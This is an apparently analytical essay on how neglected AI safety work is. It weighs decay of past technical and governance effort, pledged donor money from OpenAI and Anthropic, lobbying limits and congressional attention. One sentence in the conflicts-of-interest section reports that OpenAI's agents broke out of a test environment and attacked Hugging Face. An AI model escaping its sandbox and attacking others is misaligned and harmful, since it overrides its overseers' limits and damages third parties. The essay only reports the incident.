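Annual decay rates of 10% for technical work and 40% for governance work would fit a world where theoretical results last but policy staff spend most of their time on consultations and briefings that soon go out of date. Rates of 50% and 0% would fit a world where each new kind of AI model makes old safety research obsolete, while laws and agencies stay in place. The ranking can also reverse when technical work decays much more slowly than 50% a year. If governance work kept all its value, the two stocks would be equal once technical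 work decayed at 14% a year, a half-life of just under five years.

Fast decay keeps a field's stock small, but a newcomer's own work loses value at the same rate, so a field with fast decay isn't necessarily better to join. At the 40% rate, governance work keeps 67% of its value after one year and 14% after five, while technical work decaying at 10% keeps 90% and 61%. For someone who cares about results five years from now, this difference outweighs the advantage of joining a field with a stock 2.9 times smaller. The smaller stock is an advantage only for work that produces results soon, such as advice on a bill that legislators will vote on this year.

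### How much work people have already done

The increase from 1.27 to 1.75 depends on the growth rates, and the governance rate is doubtful because the formula assumes exponential growth. A straight line fitted McAleese's governance data well. The next table keeps decay at zero and changes only the assumption about past staffing.

| How past staffing is estimated | Technical stock | Governance stock | Ratio |
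|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth of 21% and 30% | 3,250 | 1,860 | 1.75 |
| Growth since 2022 with constant sizes, 16% and 18% | 4,180 | 2,950 | 1.4 |
| Growth between the 2022 and 2025 counts, 26% and 71% | 2,680 | 910 | 2.9 |
| 21% for technical, a straight line from zero in 2010 for governance | 3,250 | 3,670 | 0.9 |
| Each organisation's size times its years of operation | 2,920 | 2,380 | 1.2 |

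The last method multiplies each organisation's staff in McAleese's table by the number of years since it opened, so it needs no growth curve. It includes three technical organisations that closed in 2024. The resulting ratio is almost the same as the ratio for yearly effort. On these figures, the average governance worker's employer is 4.9 years old and the average technical researcher's is 4.0, so there is little sign that governance is the younger field.

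This tally still assumes constant staff sizes, so it counts 450 person-years of technical safety work at Google DeepMind, which is certainly too many. But it uses more of the data than a single growth rate does, and it suggests that 1.75 overstates the difference between the two stocks. Staff numbers for the largest ten or so employers in each past year would improve the estimate a lot.

### How quickly past work loses value

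*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who builds up stocks of research and influence before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence ranges from personal connections to legislation. Both stocks can lose value. Research becomes less relevant when people start to build AI in a different way, and influence over one developer is worth less if another is more likely to build AGI first.

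A research method can lose favour quickly, as sparse autoencoders did at Google DeepMind, but researchers who learned to study the inside of a model with that method keep many of their skills. Ideas can also outlast the organisation that produced them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but 80,000 Hours still uses the version of the ITN framework that it developed with the institute's staff.

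Policy work can lose its value suddenly. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up the same year, continued under a new name. A rule can also become less useful while still in force, as American chip export controls did when companies could get round them by using the chips remotely.

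A single value of d is therefore a rough average across work that lasts for decades and work that is soon worthless. These cases make it hard to defend treating all technical research as permanent or all governance work as temporary, but they don't show which field has the higher average.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, so a dollar buys less of it over time even if past gains remain. Someone who counts only the people working to reduce AI risk will miss this, because those people's success depends partly on how many others are lobbying for something else.

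### When people will need the results

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in 2014 about how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" and see distant threats less clearly than close ones. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

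Other considerations favour starting early. A change of direction helps more if it comes sooner, and so does training, because people have longer to use their new skills. Recruiting can multiply effort, and Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through stages in order, so a large team hired at the last minute can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least certain about this effect.

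When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. With that much time, he thought specific research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He recommended doing more work on growth or direction over the following decade.

On this view, a stock of person-years adds together work of very different value. Nearsightedness is a reason to give old technical research less weight, even if it isn't obsolete, because more of it probably addressed the wrong questions. Early recruiting deserves more weight. But the stock already includes the later work of the people early organisers recruited, so multiplying the organisers' own time by ten as well would count some of the benefit twice.

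Cotton-Barratt then pointed out another reason for early research, which Ord added to the essay. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and early research is a hedge against it arriving soon. In that case, few people will have worked on it by then, so each of them will have made more difference.

Cotton-Barratt's models also show that the correct R depends on what would happen without the extra work.

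| Situation | What R should be |
|---|---|
| A single funder decides whether to do research now or next year | All spending so far |
| Other people will solve the problem eventually, and their funding grows steadily | Current annual spending |
| The solution must come before a deadline, and extra work doesn't affect what others do | All relevant work before the deadline, past and future |
| The same deadline, but a 1% increase in past work leads to 1% more work in future | All work so far |

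Annual spending is the right measure in the second case because extra work only brings the solution forward. If 1,000 people are working on the problem when somebody solves it, one extra person-year brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year. If growth is steady, future staffing is proportional to current staffing, so the current figure can stand in for it. Cotton-Barratt applied this to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar would then produce about $22 of benefit.

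Models with a deadline fit alignment better than fusion, because a way to control advanced AI may be worth nothing if it arrives after a catastrophe, while a late solution to fusion is still worth having. Cotton-Barratt (2015) used these models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* to compare safety work for two scenarios, one in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it takes 20 to 70 years.

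He collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work on it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these makes extra work on the early problem 3.3 times as valuable. If past work instead leads to a proportional amount of future work, only past work counts. The median guess was that the later problem had already received three times as much, which makes work on the early one 0.66 times as valuable. The individual guesses varied a lot, and replacing the median guess of ten with the lowest guess, 1.4, cuts 3.3 to about 0.5.

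The same method can include future effort in the comparison between technical and governance work. This table assumes that both fields continue to grow at McAleese's fitted rates from 2025 and that no work loses its value.

| Year of the deadline | Total technical person-years | Total governance person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5,800 | 4,100 | 1.4 |
| 2030 | 8,400 | 6,900 | 1.2 |
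| 2035 | 21,900 | 25,700 | 0.85 |
| 2038 | 38,800 | 56,500 | 0.7 |

Governance has the larger total if the deadline is later than about 2033. This result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 30% a year, governance would have about 14,800 staff in 2038, whereas linear growth from zero in 2010 would give only about 900. If future work grows in proportion to past work, the ratio depends only on the existing stocks and stays at 1.75 whatever the deadline.

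Ord still thinks the arrival date of transformative AI is very uncertain. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median but could not rule out arrival within nine months. He had similarly argued for planning under uncertainty in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), and *Monday AI Radar 18* reports his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival and also build institutions and treaties that may take many years.

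With a range this wide, a donor needs to average 1/R, as Cotton-Barratt notes, rather than the amount of future effort. This gives the most weight to scenarios with little time left. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 2028 or 2038. Averaged over both dates, governance receives about 36% more total work than technical research. But the average of 1/R is 1.3 times as high for governance, because its total is so small if the deadline comes in 2028. The next person-year would therefore achieve more in governance, assuming the two fields are equally important and tractable.

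Short timelines also make it more urgent to spend money. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their AI risk capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending at most 3%. The highest rate was for a hard problem and a median AGI date of 2030. These results depend on their guesses about returns and growth, and their model treats all funders as one.

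Their model also departs from logarithmic returns. Their measure of success is 0.04 with a hundredth of the assumed $4 billion starting budget, 0.09 with a tenth, 0.32 with the full amount and 0.67 with ten times as much. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would add the same amount. The model assumes an S-shaped curve, in which extra preparation achieves little at first and much more once the field is moderately well prepared. If this is right, the next dollar loses value more slowly as the field grows than the 1/R rule implies.

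AI systems may also do much of the future work. *Which questions can't we punt*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that research now is worth less if AI is likely to do large amounts of work on the same topic later. It estimates that a 90% chance of this makes research now a tenth as valuable, but says the chance is probably not often that high. The post advises against ruling out topics for this reason, because the best topic of one kind is often more than twice as good as the best of another. But if AI takes over technical research sooner than it takes over negotiations between governments, projections from human headcounts will underestimate future technical effort by more than future governance effort. Governance will then be more neglected than those projections suggest.

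## Money pledged but not yet spent

Donors have promised far more money to good causes, including AI safety, than they have paid out. Committed capital is money pledged or set aside for giving but not yet spent. It differs from the stock of past effort, which has already produced research and trained people. 80,000 Hours' scale scores annual spending, so it leaves out committed capital. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that donors connected with OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have about $370 billion to give away. Treating all of that as one year's spending on AI risk would give a neglectedness score below zero.

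Nobody has hired a researcher with this money yet, so it hasn't used up any of today's opportunities. But a donor who can save for later, or a student choosing a career, still needs to guess how much of it will arrive and what it will pay for.

### The main pools

The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). EconoTimes put the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of that year, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares (*OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025.

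The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health research and what it calls AI resilience. When the foundation announced its first grants, it had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to Newsday. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report on the foundation's tax filing.

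| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares and rights to shares, end of 2025 | $167 billion |
| Pledge for health research and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| Grants approved by December 2026 | $1 billion |
| Grants approved by late September 2026 | over $750 million |
| Grants paid by late September 2026 | nearly $200 million |
| AI resilience grants in preparation, June 2026 | over $130 million |

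The September figures come from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, which Manifund cites. Inside Philanthropy points out that the $1 billion goal counts grant agreements the foundation has approved, not cash it has paid. In September the foundation had paid about a quarter of what it had approved. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil its pledge.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) assumed that they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion. She reports that they own 12–18%, so it could be worth as much as $130 billion. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the founders can give away their shares without losing voting control, so they don't need to delay giving to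 keep it.

Another pool of money comes from Anthropic's employees, partly because the company generously matches their donations. Many use donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, with no deadline. Ransohoff started from an estimate that employees had $20–40 billion in these funds when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling this to a $900 billion valuation gives $51–103 billion, and she used $60 billion. This money is more secure than the founders' pledge in one respect, in that donors cannot take it back.

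Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is smaller but has been spending for years. The couple signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, in 2010. Their fortune, which came mainly from Facebook, has supplied most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, about half of it in a one-off increase for global health charities. Press estimates of the couple's fortune usually fall between $10 billion and $20 billion, so they would be giving away 10–20% of it that year if they supplied the full $2 billion. The annual totals for AI safety already include what they spend on it, so only the money they have pledged but not yet spent counts as committed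 capital.

### How much might arrive each year

Ransohoff added the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which she valued at $220 billion, to the two Anthropic pools. She assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion. She considered this conservative, since foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, annual spending would be around $100 billion.

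At a July debate recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded Ransohoff's estimate to $400 billion and $40 billion a year. He called 10% "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. He later repeated the $40 billion figure to the news site Semafor, saying it depended on both companies listing their shares. As TNW points out, this is essentially Ransohoff's model, so his figure does not corroborate hers.

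Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger, thought the estimate might be far too high. In earlier periods of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1–1.5% a year despite public campaigns urging them to give more. Reich expects wealth advisers to encourage Anthropic's employees to leave their money in donor-advised funds. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports 15–20%, but it doesn't publish figures for individual accounts. The average could therefore include a few donors who empty their accounts quickly and many who give nothing.

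Reich's 1–1.5% and Berger's 20% partly describe different things. Reich's figure is for what rich people give from their own wealth, which fits the founders' shares, while Berger's is for money donors have already put into a fund. Suppose the founders give 1.5% of $90 billion, employees' funds pay out 20% of $60 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5% of $220 billion. Together that is about $24 billion a year, or 6.6% of the assets. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year by law. For now it is moving much more slowly, and the $1 billion it has approved is only 0.6% of its stake at the end of 2025.

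Other sceptics doubt the pledges themselves. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the projections speculative and asks whether founders and employees will keep promises they made before their companies went public. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the current excitement to earlier enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and expects the new money to change less than people think.

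Reich also gave a reason why the estimate might be too low. Donors who expect advanced AI to create abundance within 10 or 20 years have little reason to save money beyond then, and those who also fear a catastrophe before that point have a strong reason to spend now. This would affect AI safety more than most causes.

### Discounting the pledges

Most of this money will go to other causes, and some may never arrive. A rough estimate for catastrophic AI risk multiplies four numbers:

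expected money per year = assets × payout rate × share going to catastrophic AI risk × chance that the money arrives

With assets of $400 billion and a payout rate of 10%, the result in billions of dollars a year is:

| Share going to catastrophic AI risk | 25% chance | 50% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 8 |

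Philanthropists probably spent about $1.2 billion on AI safety in 2026. Adding $0.1 billion would hardly change the field's neglectedness score of 3.8, but adding $8 billion would reduce it to 2.1. If $370 billion were paid out at the lower rate of 6.6% a year and 10% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2.4 billion a year. A 50% chance of this happening gives an expected $1.2 billion a year, which would double the field's funding.

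The share is hard to estimate because the donors differ so much. About half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 money goes to AI, well above the highest share in the table. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience would be 13% of the grants it has approved, but resilience includes biological and cyber defences and AI's effects on young people. The foundation is also spending more than $125 million on scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and has announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time.

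Each doubt should lower only one of the four numbers. Someone who uses a payout rate of 1% because donors may break their promises should not also reduce the chance of arrival for that reason. The value of the assets also needs a date, because it can change. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged over two months, which makes it harder to assume that its shares will keep rising.

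### What happened to FTX's money

Donors have counted on pledged money before. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, the movement to which GiveWell and 80,000 Hours belong. Roughly a third of it belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away nearly all his wealth.

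The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, with AI as one of its main funding areas. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, and by September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

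Other donors' wealth fell at the same time. Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, whose share price fell by nearly two thirds during 2022. The field therefore lost one large funder just as the other had less to give. Today's new pools of money depend on only two companies in the same industry, but both sell products that many people use, and neither is accused of the fraud that destroyed FTX.

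Expected total spending is a misleading figure when money tends to arrive or disappear all at once. Suppose spending on AI safety is $1.2 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance that another $4 billion a year will arrive. The expected total is $3.2 billion. Under the 1/R rule, a donor who used that figure would conclude that a dollar saved until then will do only 38% as much good as a dollar spent now. But the total will be either $1.2 billion or $5.2 billion, and averaging the value of a dollar over both cases gives 62%.

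Saving still looks worse than spending in this example, since the donor's investments would have to grow by about 60% to make up the difference. But some reserves would be very valuable if the AI money failed to arrive. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding. A donor who wants to provide that kind of insurance should keep the reserve in assets that wouldn't fall along with AI shares.

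TNW warns that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when the case for scrutiny was strongest. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall. If stalled progress caused it, the danger might also be further away, and the field could manage with less money for a while.

### Whether future money makes work today more valuable

Berger concludes that donors who have cash now should spend it faster. If much more money is coming, the most cost-effective funding gaps may already be filled by the time donors who wait are ready to spend.

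Coefficient Giving also argues that the prospect of new money makes it more valuable to build organisations now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same grant in two years. An organisation that starts with ten people in 2026 might use $50 million well in 2028, while one founded in 2028 probably could not. Coefficient gives this as a reason to expand in all its causes, not only AI. Ransohoff similarly thinks there are far too few good organisations to absorb the money.

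This doesn't follow from logarithmic returns alone. In the square-root model of funding and talent, logarithmic returns make one more worker worth the same however much funding there is. If returns fall more slowly, as with the exponent of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, quadrupling the funding makes another worker about 1.5 times as valuable. If they fall faster, with an exponent of 1.5, it makes another worker only 0.7 times as valuable, because the extra money has already achieved much of what was possible.

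In the model, money can also replace people fairly easily. If a project cannot start without an experienced founder or a grantmaker to assess it, extra money makes those people more valuable than the model implies. Grantmakers were already the bottleneck in 2026. The prospect of hundreds of billions of dollars should therefore not discourage jobseekers with these skills. People who plan to earn a high salary and donate from it have more reason to reconsider, because their gifts would arrive at the same time as everyone else's.

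The argument depends on the money arriving. An organisation that triples its staff because it expects new donors will have to lay people off if those donors don't appear, as happened to some FTX grantees. Coefficient accepts that it doesn't know how much money will come or when. It says it is also expanding because transformative AI may arrive soon, which would justify faster spending even without new donors.

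### Restrictions on funding governance work

The new money may be easier to use for technical research than for governance work, because US tax law limits how much charities can lobby. A charity that chooses to follow a fixed spending limit can use 20% of its first $500,000 for lobbying and smaller percentages of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year can spend $400,000, or 8%, on lobbying, while one that spends $50 million can spend only $1 million, or 2%. If $1 billion a year were split evenly among 20 such charities, they could spend at most $20 million on lobbying.

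Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying or set aside for it, though they can give general support to charities that lobby. 501(c)(4) nonprofits can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. Anthropic's founders could fund such groups with the shares they still own. Employees usually can't do this with shares they have put into donor-advised funds, because these funds mostly give to charities.

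These limits apply to attempts to influence legislation. A charity can study AI policy, publish balanced analysis of a bill or respond to a regulator's consultation without using up its allowance. The limits therefore hardly affect research institutes but seriously affect advocacy groups, which Dickens's review singled out as neglected.

Donors who own shares in AI companies may also have financial reasons to avoid funding some governance work. A law that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it had approved by December. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that more than 60 organisations have joined a coalition to make sure the foundation's assets serve the public. The foundation's stated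 priorities for AI resilience include the safety of AI models but do not mention regulation. The foundation has not published a list of its resilience grants, so outsiders cannot tell whether it avoids funding work that might harm the company.

Owning shares does not always have this effect. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But legislators may distrust a think tank that AI shareholders fund, even if the shareholders attach no conditions.

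Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this problem when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the policies they fund. Any profits therefore go to the charity rather than to AI safety. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

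Astralis, a governance funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This rules out the $150 billion that Ransohoff attributes to Anthropic's founders and employees, which is about 40% of her total. Astralis has still grown quickly with money from other donors.

The organisation that hosts a fund can also restrict what the fund supports. EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The fund's outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, also covers governance, but by November it had published no grants, and small policy projects had few other places to apply.

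Conflicts of interest can affect technical work too. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If shareholders in AI companies funded such investigations instead, the findings would be harder to trust. The new money is probably less available for work that might delay AI companies' products or reduce their profits than for research the companies would welcome.

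A modest restriction could greatly change the balance between technical and governance work. Suppose each spends $600 million a year, and $2 billion a year of new money arrives, but governance can use only a quarter of it. Technical work would then have $2.1 billion a year and governance $1.1 billion. Under the 1/R rule, the next dollar would do 1.9 times as much good in governance, if the two were equally important and tractable. The most useful donors to governance would be people who own no AI shares and are willing to give without a tax deduction.

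## Political attention as a resource

Money and staff are of limited use to governance work if nobody in power is paying attention. A think tank can draft an excellent AI law, but it can't pass until legislators find time to consider it. They can hold only so many hearings and votes in a year, and time spent on AI takes time away from other issues, such as health care. Political attention is therefore scarce in much the same way as money, and a measure of how neglected AI governance is could reasonably include it. Attention is harder to measure than money because it has no obvious unit and much of the attention AI receives has nothing to do with catastrophe.

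### How issues compete

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) describes newspapers, legislative committees, courts and campaign groups as arenas with a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has a limited number of pages and a committee a limited number of hearing days, so the number of problems that the public takes seriously depends on how much room the arenas have, rather than on how many serious problems exist. When the arenas are full, a new problem has to displace an old one.

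Hilgartner and Bosk also noticed that people compete to define a problem as well as to promote it. People could define AI as a problem of unemployment, child safety, rivalry with China or human extinction. Attention to AI could grow a lot while attention to extinction shrinks, because most people have come to define the problem another way.

Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), explained why public attention to a problem tends to fade. At first only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix it. People gradually lose interest as they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. For a long time afterwards, attention returns only now and then. Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others.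 Catastrophic AI risk fits fairly well, since no catastrophe has hurt anyone yet and many people like using AI.

Public attention fades quickly, but Downs thought that the agencies and programmes set up at its height usually outlast it, so a problem gets more effort afterwards than it did before anyone discovered it.

Whether those institutions help depends on the kind of attention that created them. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that small groups of specialists run most areas of policy with little change for years, until a burst of wider attention disrupts the arrangement. After the Second World War, attention to nuclear power was mostly enthusiastic, and Congress created a commission and a joint committee that promoted the industry. When attention turned critical about 25 years later, opponents took the issue to other committees,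 courts and state regulators, and the old arrangement collapsed.

AI has also had attention from politicians who are enthusiastic about it. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues organised nine forums on AI, and the next year their main spending recommendation was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. Counting the forums as resources for AI safety would therefore include a good deal of effort to speed AI up.

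### Concern and salience in 2026

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue, salience is how much weight they give it relative to other issues, and action is what they or their representatives then do. In the United States, all the evidence from 2026 points to high concern about AI but very low salience.

In late September, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. These figures come from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In another poll from that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

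These results do not depend on the wording of a single question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI, excluding polls that anyone could sign up to answer. More people were negative than positive in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

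Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a slightly stronger claim than the question supports. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still be "somewhat concerned", and may never have considered the possibility before the interviewer raised it.

Letting people name the problems themselves is a better test of salience. Every month Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of people named in August, September and October 2026, up from below 0.5% from May to July.

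The July poll had a sample of 1,200, so fewer than six people gave an answer in that category. By comparison, Gallup (2026) found that 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. People could name more than one problem, and the answers added up to 133%, so the low figure for AI doesn't just reflect people ranking it second. Gallup may have classified some worries about AI under unemployment, but only 1% of people named unemployment.

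A single month at 1% would be weak evidence of an increase since July, because 1% of such a sample is about 12 people. Three consecutive months at 1% make a real increase more likely. Still, about 73 times as many people expressed concern about human survival as named technology among the country's most important problems.

Some polls seem to measure priorities but don't make respondents choose between issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the question was about the government's approach to AI, so respondents didn't have to weigh AI against other issues, such as inflation, and they could rate any number of goals as very important.

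Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion on science at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't "very front of mind" for most people. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure". Before the 2026 midterm elections, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked voters which party would do better on seven issues. On AI, 16% gave no opinion, compared with 4–6% on each of the other six.

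People's answers also seem to depend on the options offered. A Quinnipiac University poll put Democrats ahead of Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, and 13% volunteered that there was no difference. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, at 23% and 21%, with 39% trusting neither. The polls covered slightly different populations, but their results would probably have been closer if voters had firm views on the parties' AI policies.

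When an issue has low salience, politicians can safely ignore what people want on it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' leading priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. A voter can want guardrails and still choose a candidate who opposes them but has a better plan for the cost of living.

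Gallup's question doesn't measure everything that matters in politics. A small, organised minority can have a lot of influence without showing up in a national poll. For example, only 1% of people named the environment in October too, yet environmental groups have many members and experienced lobbyists. A serious accident could also quickly turn widespread concern into salience.

### Attention inside Congress

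Congressional staff seem to have noticed that AI is a low priority for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. 6% chose AI and data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Staff were guessing voters' priorities, not giving their own, but these guesses probably affect what they advise their bosses to work on. The category also includes local disputes about data centres, so the figure for AI risk alone would be lower.

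One analyst tried to measure the attention of every member of Congress directly, for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on three scales: how seriously they took AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks), how concerned they were about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The China scale, for example, ran from 0 for a member who did not mention the country to 100 for one who had no other motive.

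Roughly 20 members, or about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 others. The analyst compared the scores with a measure of ideology and found no partisan pattern in who took AGI seriously. Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, though they were few and the rest of the distribution looked random. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

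The analyst named 21 members and described each one's views, so readers can separate those who worry about catastrophe from those who only expect AI to be powerful.

| Analyst's description of members who take AGI seriously | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Concerned about safety, with a qualification | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mainly concerned about something else, usually China | 6 | 1 | 7 |
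| Total | 10 | 11 | 21 |

A third of the members who take AGI seriously therefore mostly want to win a race to build it. That group includes Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie and Bruce Westerman, who chair House committees and so have more say over the agenda than most members. A headcount gives each of them the same weight as a new member who chairs no committee.

The descriptions are also rather generous. The analyst counted Dan Crenshaw as possibly concerned about safety because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and included Jill Tokuda on the basis of very few statements. The quotation for Josh Hawley is about transhumanism, the idea of using technology to transcend human limits, and doesn't mention losing control of AI. By contrast, Ted Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Three of the members the analyst considered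 strongest on safety have technical training. Lieu has a degree in computer science, Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies.

The analyst checked the published quotations and found few errors in what Claude had collected, but described GPT-4o's scores as noisy. A bigger problem is that public statements only show what members choose to say. A member who worries privately about AI looks the same in the count as one who has never thought about it. Members who talk to reporters every day also have more chances to say something quotable. The count is probably out of date too, because the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Still, the number would have to rise very sharply before most of Congress was taking AGI seriously.

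Hearings are easier to count. A project started by Baumgartner and Jones classifies congressional hearings by subject, so researchers can follow attention to an issue over decades. But a hearing on AI can cover many subjects besides catastrophic risk. At one in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. A search of the transcript for mentions of extinction would count this exchange, even though the discussion turned to employment.

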